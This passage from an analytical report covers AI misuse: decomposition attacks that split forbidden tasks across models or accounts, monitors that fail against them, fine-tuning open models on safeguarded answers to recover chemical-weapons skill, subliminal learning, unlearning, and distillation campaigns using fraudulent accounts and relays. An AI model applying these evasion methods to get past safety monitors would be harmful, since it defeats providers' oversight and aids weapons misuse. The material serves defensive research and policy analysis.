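The guarantee covers only attackers whose starting beliefs are on a list, and the proof gives no method for drawing up that list. An incomplete list is a problem because the size of a leak depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is right. A novice who learns one of the facts raises the probability they give the right answer from 0.25 to 0.5, a leak of 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35 nats. Someone who already knew the other fact raises it from 0.5 to 1, a leak of about 0.69 nats. A provider that planned only for novices would underestimate this second leak by half.

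The provider can't observe what attackers know, which changes whenever someone publishes a paper or a better public model. If the provider considers more kinds of attacker to be safe, the worst case can only get worse, and the product may have to answer fewer questions. The proof also takes the forbidden questions and their answers as given, which doesn't suit a skill such as finding flaws. Its bound on leaks over several questions assumes that the attacker's questions are fixed in advance, but the attacker in the experiments wrote the last three after reading the first three answers. It would be hard to build a working product on these assumptions, but the trade-off doesn't depend on a particular filter, so a better filter wouldn't remove it.

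### Combining a strong model with a weak one

Attackers can also split a task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A strong model with good safety training will do the difficult part, and a weak open model will do the rest.

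In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program without being told about the flaw, and Llama 2 70B then edited it to insert the flaw. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 tasks, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. Other models gained less from Opus's help: Mistral 7B rose from 24% to 50%, and Mixtral from 25% to 31%. GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the results, and all the models are now old.

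Opus never wrote anything harmful, so there was no reason for it to refuse. A provider could therefore test its restricted model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still be helping attackers. Success rates generally rose when either model improved, so an unchanged permitted product might also become more useful to attackers when someone else releases a better open model for the easy part.

### Monitors that look at many requests

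Several requests together might reveal an attacker even when no single one does, but it is hard to catch attackers this way without blocking too many honest people. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that a company can tolerate blocking only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so the useful measure is how many attacks a monitor catches at a chosen false alarm rate.

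Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a filter that checks one request at a time. Even after training on similar attacks, it ranked a harmful sub-question above a harmless one only 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for jailbreaks was 89%. They then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests. A language model reads these requests together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the corresponding score rose from 71% to 86%. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can displace recent requests by sending harmless ones. Enough harmless requests still raised the number of false alarms considerably. The monitor also needs to know which requests come from the same user.

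*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked like routine security jobs. Anthropic later uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

In one study of attacks that split a forbidden task into permitted ones, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only a narrow task. The open model solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. A standard monitor caught this attack a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

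Their own monitor compares requests across accounts. It scores each request for suspicion, converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a group collects enough suspicious material, a language model checks the related conversations together for signs that they belong to one attack. The monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one, with almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a large provider would presumably have far more.

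*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a provider that knows nothing about who sends a request. One model is trained to recognise fragments of the same harmful plan, even when they concern different subjects. A second model checks that requests haven't been grouped merely because they share a harmless topic. TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful plans that were new to it, with false alarms on less than 0.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day could still wrongly block nearly 2,000 of them.

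### When the provider can't see who combines the answers

A few months later, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team with the same lead author, published a much less encouraging result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse and split them into 365 pieces that models will supply. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Earlier tests had mostly measured whether monitors could tell attacks from unrelated traffic. In this test, the harmless requests differed from the attacker's only in that nobody combined the answers.

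The researchers allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within those limits, the best practical monitor let 97.6% of attacks succeed, and TwinGate stopped none. When they dropped the 0.5% limit and adjusted TwinGate to catch more attacks, it blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

Better understanding of the requests doesn't solve this. The researchers also tested monitors that knew exactly which piece each request would supply, and varied whose requests the monitor added together:

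| Requests the monitor adds together | Attacks that succeed | Matching harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each visible account's, when the attacker uses a new account every time | 100% | 0% |
| Everybody's | 0% | 22% |
| Each real person's, which a provider can't normally see | 0% | 0% |

The reason is fairly simple. If an attacker's request looks the same as those of n harmless users, a monitor can only be sure of blocking it by blocking all n of them too. Blocking it half the time costs n/2 harmless requests on average. In general, even an ideal monitor can't push the success rate below

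1 − B/D,

where B is the expected number of matching harmless requests it blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. With one harmless request for each of the 365 pieces, D is 91, or about 25% of them. Under the 1% limit, B is 3.65, so about 96% of attacks get through.

This formula assumes that the attacker makes one attempt and that accounts give no clue about who is attacking. If harmless users return through familiar accounts while attackers use new ones, a monitor can block newcomers' first requests. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of matching requests. But at a 1% limit, attackers' success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Attackers also learn from what gets blocked. In another test, a simple learning program that saw only whether its own requests went through succeeded 99.4%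 of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach.

The tasks and traffic were artificial, and the monitors did better when matching harmless requests were scarce. With only one matching harmless request for each attack request, the best monitor within the limits let 40% of attacks through on the first attempt, though 84% after five attempts. A restricted model with a few dozen vetted customers might be closer to this case because few people would ask it for the same pieces. But each permitted product adds more people who ask similar questions.

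### Many people in one account, one person in many products

The scanner firm's account can look like a single user to the provider, even if the firm serves 2,000 customers. A monitor that keeps the account's 30 most suspicious requests could end up with requests from 30 different people, which together might look like one elaborate attack. If the provider blocks the account, all 2,000 customers lose the scanner. If it raises the threshold for blocking to avoid this, a real attacker can hide among the other customers.

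One person can also spread questions over several products, for example by putting one to the code scanner, another to a company's help desk and a third to a research assistant. The provider then sees requests from three legitimate business accounts, or fewer if some of the products use another company's model. Comparing requests across accounts could help, but only for accounts with the same provider.

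The product's own instructions can confuse this comparison, because the firm's software may wrap every customer's question in the same text. In Sun and colleagues' test data, the harmless requests all began with the same 162 characters, and several monitors seemed almost perfect at telling them from attacks. Once the researchers removed this opening, the monitors did little better than chance. A monitor that watches permitted products could likewise learn to recognise a product's template instead of an attack.

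Safety identifiers, if reported honestly, would let the provider tell the scanner's customers apart, but linking one customer across products is harder. Two products that hash the same email address in the same way would send the same identifier. However, this would also let the provider track people across unrelated services, and an attacker could avoid being linked by using a second address.

The firm often knows more about its customers than the provider does, because it handles their logins and payments. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, and control over how people use the answers. The scanner firm could require a payment card for each account and charge for every scan, which would make new identities and repeated attempts more expensive. It could also accept only source code and return only fixed fields. These limits would rule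 out most sub-questions, which a research assistant that answers anything in free text would still accept.

Charges, like spending caps, do little to stop an attacker who needs only a few answers. The tasks in Sun and colleagues' experiments had two to six pieces, so an attacker could pay for a separate account for each piece.

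## Training on harmless answers to gain a harmful skill

An attacker who splits up a forbidden question has to go back to the stronger model for each new one. Training might remove that dependence. The attacker could collect a strong model's harmless answers, fine-tune an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on them, and hope that it also gets better at harmful tasks.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on a safeguarded model's answers about harmless compounds, then tested them on eight tasks about chemical weapons. In the main experiment, the most improved open model closed about 39% of its performance gap with the stronger model.

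### How the experiment worked

Kaunismaa and colleagues usually used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, and their main open model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B altered to never refuse. They chose 5,000 harmless compounds, had Claude write a question about making each one, and collected Claude's answers. They then fine-tuned Llama on the questions and answers.

The researchers wanted to know whether harmless material was enough by itself, so they filtered the data more strictly than a real attacker, who would use any answer they could get. Claude rated three times, on a scale from 1 to 5, how useful each compound might be for weapons, and the team dropped any compound with an average above 2. This screen relied on a model's judgement, so a few risky items could have got through.

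The team also had to rule out simpler explanations for any gain. Fine-tuning might help no matter which model writes the answers, so they trained Llama on its own answers as a comparison. The same facts might be freely available, so they trained another copy on open chemistry textbooks. The training sets were roughly similar in size, at 7 to 14 million tokens each.

Length was another problem, because longer answers tend to get higher marks. On the task where this mattered most for Llama, an extra 1,000 characters raised the score by about 11% of the gap between the two models. If fine-tuning had only taught Llama to write 8,000 characters instead of 4,000, Llama would have seemed to close 44% of the gap without getting any better at chemistry. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore adjusted their length instructions until answers averaged about 6,200 characters, and discarded test answers more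 than 1,000 characters above or below that length.

### Grading dangerous answers

Earlier researchers had graded answers to these eight tasks by counting technical keywords, but a procedure can score well on that measure even if its steps are in an impossible order. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare each answer with several reference answers. It judged three or four parts of each task separately and gave a score from 0 to 8, where 4 meant the answer was as good as the references. The references didn't have to be correct, since they only provided a fixed point for comparison.

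To check the comparison method, experts in chemical weapons judged 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks. The method matched the experts' choice in 88% of pairs. Keyword counting matched it in 75%, barely better than always choosing the longer answer (72%). The team also planted realistic mistakes in good answers. The comparison method lowered the score for 50.9% of the mistakes, and keyword counting for 10.5%.

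The new method is clearly better, but it still missed about half of the planted mistakes, and one wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure. High scores may therefore overstate how useful an answer would be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote both the training answers and some of the reference answers, so a model that learned to produce answers like Claude's might have had a slight advantage.

### Performance gap recovered

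The main measure is called performance gap recovered:

(tuned − weak) / (strong − weak).

Here "weak" is the open model's score before training, "tuned" is its score afterwards, and "strong" is the stronger model's score. Suppose the open model scores 2.0 before training and 2.8 afterwards, while the stronger model scores 4.0. Training has closed 0.8 points of the 2.0-point gap, or 40%. The result is negative if training lowered the open model's score, and above 100% if the tuned model outscored the stronger one.

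Llama 3.3 70B recovered an average of 38.8% of the gap across the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four open models, recovered 24.7%. These figures depend heavily on the grading method, and keyword counting would have given 61.5% for the 70B model. Neither training on textbooks (−4.6%) nor training on questions and answers made from them (−1.7%) helped. Training on the open models' own answers helped little or not at all.

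These percentages measure how much of the gap to the stronger model a tuned model recovers, not its chance of success. A tuned model that recovers 39% of the gap hasn't necessarily completed 39% of the tasks, and even the stronger model's answers might not work.

### What made the training more effective

Stronger source models produced better students. When Claude 4 Opus wrote the harmless answers, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the gap. Kaunismaa and colleagues still measured that gap up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 71.1% doesn't show how close Llama came to Opus. In the invented example, a tuned score of 3.42 would close 71% of the gap to a model that scores 4.0, but only 47% of the gap to one that scores 5.0. The starting Llama model stayed the same throughout, but it did better when trained on answers from each newer Anthropic and OpenAI release that the team tried.

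More training data also helped, though performance on some tasks levelled off at about 500 answers while performance on others was still improving at 10,000. This was the only experiment that didn't control for answer length, so longer answers may account for some of the improvement.

The subject of the harmless answers made a large difference. The dangerous tasks mostly concern organic chemistry, the chemistry of carbon compounds, and several involve synthesis, which means making a compound from simpler ones. Using one method to generate all the training sets, the team compared several subjects:

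| Subject of the harmless answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Organic chemistry, synthesis | 33.7% |
| Organic chemistry, no synthesis | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
| Inorganic chemistry, synthesis | 7.4% |

The difference between the top two rows is within the margin of error, but the drop to inorganic chemistry is much larger. That drop suggests that Llama learned more than Claude's style, because Claude wrote all of these answers in a similar format. The figure for biology probably overstates the transfer to chemistry, since one of the eight "chemical" tasks turned out to be mainly biological.

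In another comparison, the team trained Llama on openly harmful answers, after removing any that mentioned the substances in the test. This recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless organic synthesis. A filter that blocked every harmful answer would therefore have reduced the gain from training by about a third. This understates what safeguards do, because without them an attacker could skip the training, put the eight tasks to Claude directly and get its full score.

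Since nearby subjects matter most, a provider could also restrict those. Anthropic's experimental classifier system, which screens a model's inputs and outputs, nearly did this by accident. It refused 99.92% of the harmless synthesis questions, a rate that would turn away almost every chemistry student asking how to make a harmless compound. Kaunismaa and colleagues then asked it about everyday subjects that involve chemistry, such as food production, and kept 4,035 answers. Training on these still recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as training on synthesis answers from a similar model without the classifiers (47.2%).

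### Drawing out a skill or copying it

The training answers left out the compounds in the test. Unless the screening failed, anything specific the tuned Llama wrote about them came from its original training or from reasoning by analogy. Some of the skill was therefore probably latent, meaning Llama already had it in some form but seldom used it well.

A test without fine-tuning points to the same conclusion. Llama recovered 17.5% of the gap when the team put 20 of the harmless questions and answers before each task in the prompt. However, Llama may have learned some chemistry from these examples, and the answers didn't go through the same length filter.

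Other results suggest that Llama learned something new. If it had already had the skill and only needed practice to bring it out, training on its own answers should have helped more. The share of answers with a valid sequence of reactions rose from 0% of 40 answers to 11% on one task, and fell from 23% to 0% on another. The team concluded that training both adds and removes knowledge.

The rise from 0% is weaker evidence of new knowledge than it looks. If the untrained model had known the sequence but given it in only 2% of its answers, it would have had about a 45% chance of never producing it in 40 answers. The list of valid sequences also came from other models' high-scoring answers, so a sequence could count as valid without a chemist having tested it.

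My best reading of this would be a mixture, but the experiment can't give the proportions.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between teaching a model a new skill and eliciting a latent one, and later experiments could use these definitions. The distinction matters because a provider can limit what other models learn from its own model's outputs, but it can't remove a latent skill from an open model that someone else has already released.

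### From a graded answer to a laboratory

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024, and both open and restricted models have improved greatly since then. The larger uncertainty is whether improved written answers help anyone carry out the task in practice.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked on five biology tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

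The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. The trial also covered biology and mid-2025 models, not chemistry and tuned open models. Still, the models' very good results on written biology tests didn't translate into many more successful experiments.

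### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Claude's answers in the chemistry experiment were about chemistry, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the standard set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers and fine-tune a "student" on them. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never receives the instruction about owls. After training, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

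This happens partly because the teacher and student start with the same weights. The change that makes the teacher favour owls also slightly shifts the numbers it produces. Training the student to reproduce those numbers tends to push its weights in a similar direction, so it also comes to favour owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the numbers can transmit the preference only if teacher and student share the internal structures that connect the two.

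*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting point, though sharing it helps a lot when the student learns from number lists. When student and teacher had the same base model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When their base models had different initial weights and had processed the original training data in a different order, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead, sharing a base model no longer gave a consistent advantage.

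The effect also depends on how researchers train and test the student. Feng and colleagues found that it is much stronger with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Their student named cats as its favourite 87% of the time with a small add-on, compared with 3% when training could change every weight. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also produced it without an add-on, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the instruction used in the test. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the test used the same standard instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% without it.

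Training on a teacher model's unrelated answers can transfer a skill as well as a preference, such as a liking for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, which the original model did correctly 27.3% of the time. They then had the teacher answer unrelated questions and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers reached 59.8% at letter counting, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. A student from a different base model scored only 9.5% when they repeated the transfer, about the same as its control (9.3%).

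Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill the student lacked, predicting the output of an arbitrary mathematical function. When trained only on the teacher's text, the student learned the right answer format but predicted no better than always guessing the average. It learned part of the function only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and its predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the answers, compared with 92% for the teacher's. Unrelated text can therefore strengthen an existing skill, but in this test it didn't pass on a new one.

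### A student that doesn't readily regain a suppressed skill

Another 2025 paper co-written by Alex Cloud seems to point the other way. Researchers already knew that unlearning often only suppresses a skill. In *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned hazardous biology regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that text with a sentence structure similar to that of the forgotten material can bring it back, even when the text has little to do with the subject.

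Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that starting again with a new model gives better protection. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, then made it unlearn Korean. Brief training on Korean text brought the language back. But when they trained a student with random starting weights on the suppressed model's outputs, it learned good English and picked up Korean much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. They got similar results with arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division.

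One comparison isolates the effect of the starting weights. Two students learned to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean, one starting from the original bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up producing almost the same outputs as their teacher, so a test of outputs alone would not have distinguished them. But the first relearned Korean quickly and the second didn't.

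Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They mixed the suppressed model's weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase, from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. The researchers then trained the damaged model on the suppressed model's outputs until it recovered its permitted skills. A higher α gave more protection but needed more computing. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining needed. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, it also slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%.

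### What reconciles the results

The outcome depends on what the student already knows, what the training text contains and whether teacher and student share a starting point.

| Experiment | Student at the start | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaunismaa and colleagues | Different model, some chemistry | Related harmless answers | 38.8% of the gap recovered |
| Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting | Same base model, some skill | Unrelated answers | Rose from 27.3% to 59.8% |
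| Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting | Different base model, little skill | Unrelated answers | No gain |
| Dubiński and colleagues, arbitrary function | Same base model, no skill | Unrelated text | Learned only the format |
| Lee and colleagues | Random weights, no skill | Outputs of a suppressed model | Slow to relearn the skill |

Lee and colleagues' new student had no Korean ability for training to draw out, its teacher's outputs showed none, and the two models started from different weights. Llama, by contrast, already had some knowledge of chemistry, and training on Claude's answers added to it. Subliminal learning probably explains little of Llama's improvement, because Claude and Llama come from different companies and Claude's answers on inorganic chemistry helped much less.

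A provider could use Lee and colleagues' method to build a separate model for products that don't need the restricted skill, such as a help desk. Even if someone stole that model's weights, they would have to teach it most of the skill again. The method wouldn't work for the code scanner, because customers buy it to find flaws. Each report of a real flaw is an example of the restricted skill in use, so a collection of reports resembles the harmful training set in the chemistry experiment more than the harmless one. Kaunismaa and colleagues used only 5,000 answers. A scanner with 2,000 customers could produce that many reports in a few days, although the firm might well notice if one customer requested them all.

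## Distillation campaigns against American AI companies

The chemistry experiment needed only 5,000 answers, whereas American AI companies say that Chinese competitors have collected millions from their models through fraudulent accounts and resellers. They call this adversarial distillation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Distillation itself is routine, and American companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

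### What the companies and agencies reported

Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It divided the exchanges like this:

| Company | Exchanges | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings |
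| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%, which is still thirty times as many answers as the chemistry experiment used.

Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, not just to produce text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high grade. DeepSeek also asked Claude for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

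Other providers have also reported distillation campaigns. Google described a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026).

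OpenAI later disclosed a campaign aimed at its models' reasoning traces. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached 15,000. OpenAI hasn't said how many of these attempts succeeded.

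The American government took up the complaint in April, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

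### Why one request looks ordinary

In Anthropic's approximate example of the prompts it saw, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultancy might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Counting requests per account won't find a campaign like this. If 300 accounts send 30,000 variations between them, each sends an average of 100, which is modest for a business. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, though Moonshot, which used only hundreds of accounts, must have averaged thousands per account. At the peak of the July campaign, OpenAI's suspicious users averaged four prompts each.

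To detect a distillation campaign, a provider has to look at groups of accounts. The signs in the requests are high volume on a few subjects, repeated structure, and a focus on whatever is most useful for training a model. The accounts can also show signs of a campaign. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was spreading the load to avoid detection. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use or send as much traffic as a large enterprise.

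None of these signs proves much alone. Forty accounts that share a payment card could belong to a university department, and a company that sorts a million invoices will send the same template a million times. A team running a benchmark asks many hard questions about one subject. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, states that every common method of extracting a model's reasoning also has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical challenge. The evidence is stronger when several signs coincide, as when forty accounts share a card and send versions of one template in the same minute.

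OpenAI also links related accounts and acts against the whole group at once, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It does this to thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI gave no figure for how often its defences stop legitimate requests. Anthropic has put the rate of mistaken blocks by its classifiers for detecting attempts to extract reasoning below 0.1%, but that figure doesn't measure how often the company closes honest customers' accounts.

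Someone training a model on another model's answers usually needs far more of them than someone splitting up one forbidden question, so a monitor has more to find. The number depends on how much the distiller wants to copy. A distiller who wanted only a narrow skill might need 5,000 answers, about 0.03% of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported. Spread over 20,000 accounts, that would be one request for every four accounts, and a monitor would probably miss the pattern among the other traffic.

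### Spreading requests over clouds, aggregators and products

The NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies accessed the models through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies that resell the models, and aggregators that automatically hide details about the user. They also used transfer stations and premium subscriptions bought in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a provider blocks one route, software moves the requests to another.

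Suppose a campaign splits 40,000 similar requests equally among a provider's API, two clouds and an aggregator. Each company handles 10,000 of them, mixed in with its other customers' traffic. The evidence may be divided as well. A cloud company might know that 50 customers share a bank account without knowing what they ask the model, while the provider can see their questions but not the bank account.

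Resellers also serve real customers. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Each ban would also have cut off anyone else using the account.

The agencies want providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities, and OpenAI informed the Frontier Model Forum about the July campaign. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies don't specify who would organise a wider exchange or what legal protection its members would have. Telling a competitor the address of a relay server is fairly simple, but matching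 customers' behaviour across several companies is much harder to arrange because rivals would have to show each other customer information.

OpenAI has also tried to control the intermediaries directly. Since 20 November 2026, any service that connects third parties directly to OpenAI's models has needed prior approval, according to 日本時事新聞. A company that only builds a model into a feature of its own product doesn't need approval.

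The code scanner would be in that second group, and even its legitimate traffic looks like a distillation campaign because it sends thousands of requests a day in the same template, all about one valuable skill. The provider would have to either exempt the firm from its usual alarms or investigate it constantly. If it granted the exemption, it would depend on the firm to notice a distiller among the scanner's 2,000 customers.

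### Buying the conversations instead

A developer doesn't have to send any requests if a relay's operator will sell its logs of customers' conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but describes buying third-party conversations as an elusive route. Lawfare (2026) calls the logs "a wonderful by-product" for Chinese AI companies and doubts that the American government has enough leverage to do much about it.

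This route defeats detection by traffic pattern, because the requests come from programmers who want their own code fixed, not from the distiller. The requests share no template or coordinated timing, and they cover whatever the programmers are working on. A provider may still notice the relay and close its accounts, but it can't tell from the requests that someone will later train a model on them.

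If the 881 registered users of the relay that Okta found each had 20 exchanges a day, the operator would collect about 6.4 million exchanges in a year, nearly twice the number Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. The figure of 20 a day is a guess, and not all registered users are active.

A disadvantage of buying conversations is that the buyer can't choose the questions. In the chemistry experiment, answers close to the target subject helped most, so logs full of programming would mainly improve a model's programming. But MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly wanted to improve coding agents, and real users' problems may be better training material than invented ones.

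A provider can act only where conversations accumulate. It can shut down relays and forbid permitted users to sell their logs. The scanner firm, for example, has a copy of every report it has sent.

Nobody has publicly identified a buyer of relay logs, and examining a finished model wouldn't show who bought them. If a new Chinese model answers in Claude's style, its developer might have run fraudulent accounts, bought logs from a relay, or trained on web pages where people had posted Claude's answers.

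### How good the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified each of the three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved, sometimes with confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same activity. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans.

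These methods are reasonable, but Anthropic hasn't released the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the result. OpenAI published even less. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to provide any "for security reasons".

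Proof that a company's staff sent the requests wouldn't show what they did with the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude Code to write its own software. This ordinary use may break Anthropic's rules on who can use Claude, but it isn't distillation. The repeated templates and requests for grading are better evidence that a company trained a model on the answers, because it's hard to see why an ordinary programmer would send thousands of such requests.

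The reports also aren't fully independent of each other. The agencies cite MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, both of which Anthropic had described in February. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the government's investigation. The agencies may well have their own intelligence, but a reader can't tell which of their findings confirm the companies' claims and which repeat them. The accusation against Moonshot is somewhat better supported, since Anthropic and OpenAI each made it about activity on their own systems.

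The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, came out after the period the agencies give.

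The most charitable reading is that the agencies meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released more versions of V3 later that year. Some of the listed models could have contributed to those updates, although "mid-2025" would still be wrong for at least three of them. If the agencies did mean later versions, most of the list has no bearing on the original V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous. The list also does little to support the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, since that figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the first V3. SecureWorld adds that the agencies offer no cost estimate of their own.

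Moonshot's list also has an odd entry, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI has published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without a fraudulent account or a relay.

The agencies' statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns is less well supported than their other claims. SecureWorld describes it as an inference, with no direct evidence of state direction or coordination.

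### The replies, and how much distillation explains

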